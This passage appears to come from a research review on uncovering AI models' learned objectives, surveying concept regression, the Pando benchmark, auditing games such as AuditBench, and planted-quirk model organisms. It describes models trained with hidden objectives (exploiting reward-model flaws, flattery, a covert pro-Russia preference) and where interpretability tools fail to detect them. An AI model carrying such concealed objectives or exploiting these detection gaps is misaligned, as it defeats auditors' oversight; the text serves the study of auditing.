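The most direct test of concept regression is in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented 100 characters, each choosing between items of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators. Each character scored the options by a weighted sum of five attributes, with random weights between −100 and 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the characters' actual weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

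The regression clearly succeeded here, but under nearly ideal conditions. It contained exactly the five attributes that mattered, the planted rule was a weighted sum, and the new choices were of the same kind as the training choices. Plunkett and colleagues used the regression to check that the training had worked, so the remaining gap may come from imperfect learning as well as from errors in the estimates. When they asked the models to state the weights directly, the answers correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.54 and 0.50. Further training on accurate answers raised the correlation to about 0.75.

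Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, planted rules that are harder for a linear regression to detect. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy followed a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields. If the answer under such a rule is yes when exactly one of two features is present, and each feature is present half the time independently of the other, a linear regression gives both features a coefficient of zero even though they determine every decision.

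Zhong and colleagues gave another language model ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool that examines the copy's internal computations, and asked it to predict further decisions. For copies not trained to explain themselves, the results were:

| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% |
| With the best gradient-based tool | 79.7% |
| With the logit lens | 74.6% |
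| With circuit tracing | 73.3% |

Gradient-based tools estimate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The logit lens translates a network's intermediate activations into the words they make more likely. A simple program that tried decision trees consistent with the ten decisions reached 77.1% accuracy without looking inside the copies, so knowing the form of the rule helped more than most of the tools did. For rules with four fields, even the best tool reached only 60.8%.

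Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools didn't help. The identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the field affected the decision explained only another 2%. For the best gradient-based tool, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly detected what the input was about, much as a probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use. The limit of ten decisions makes the task artificially hard, since researchers can usually query a network thousands of times. The best tool's advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew.

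Unlike those two studies, auditing games require people to guess what kind of preference to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), the teams' techniques included examining learned features of the model's activations. So people can sometimes find an objective without a list of concepts that already contains it.

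Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to continue. Tools that examine or alter activations raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. Even when a tool produced relevant evidence, the investigator often failed to form the right hypothesis from it.

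*Spilling the Beans* (2025) points out that a linear probe can show whether a model has a misaligned objective, but not what that objective is. The probe can only distinguish between categories that someone chose before training it.

It is also unclear how far results on planted behaviours apply to objectives that develop in ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train models to show the same three harmless quirks, and matched how strongly the models showed each quirk. How easily four tools could detect a quirk still varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training, which suggests that tests with separately planted quirks can overstate how well the tools work.

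*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found an effect in the other direction. Planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, and across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens detected the planted behaviour better in the less damaged ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace also retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in the original Pando study, but these are correlations, and the training methods also differed in other ways.

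Most of the planted behaviours are also narrower than objectives. An investigator who discovers that a model flatters users, for example, would need further tests to learn whether it does so to win approval, and whether it would also seek approval in other ways.

### When is a good summary enough?

Many uses of a model don't require knowing its learned objective. If a company uses a reward model to choose among a few ordinary replies, and those replies resemble the ones in the regression, the regression equation should predict the model's choices well. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula supports this, since even an imperfect correlation guarantees some improvement when behaviour stays close enough to the base policy. Skalse and colleagues add that it is often unnecessary to identify a unique reward function, because all the candidates may lead to the same result in a given application. *Insights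 from the Inverse* (2024) inferred reward functions from language models trained on human feedback and used them to train other models. These often became no more toxic than models trained on the original reward, even though other reward functions would have fitted too.

A policy is close to the base policy only if it reaches similar situations as well as making similar choices. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin task, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the small differences added up and took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A researcher who relies on a regression therefore has to check that both the situations the network encounters and the choices it makes are still familiar.

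A more radical reply is that there is no further objective to find. Instrumentalists about goals hold that saying a system has a goal is a way of predicting its behaviour, and that the right description is the one that predicts best. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a related view of beliefs and desires. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also defines goals by behaviour. It compares how well an agent's path is explained by the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing some reward and by the hypothesis that it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the path of an agent that went to the goal's old location was about eight million times more probable under the reward hypothesis. For an agent that got stuck, the arbitrary-rule hypothesis fitted slightly better. The paper acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

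The instrumentalist view removes some puzzles. If the chess program with the objective of losing makes the same moves in every possible game as the one with the objective of winning, an instrumentalist can treat them as two descriptions of one program. But an instrumentalist has as much reason as anyone to want a description that also predicts behaviour beyond the training data. "Pursues the coin" and "runs to the right", for example, predicted the same behaviour only until someone moved the coin.

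The inside of the network still matters. "Runs to the right" best predicts the CoinRun agent's moves, while "gets to the wall" best predicts its critic's estimates. Only the first matters for what the agent does next if training stops. But if training continues, the critic's estimates will help to shape the actor, so predicting the agent's later behaviour requires both.
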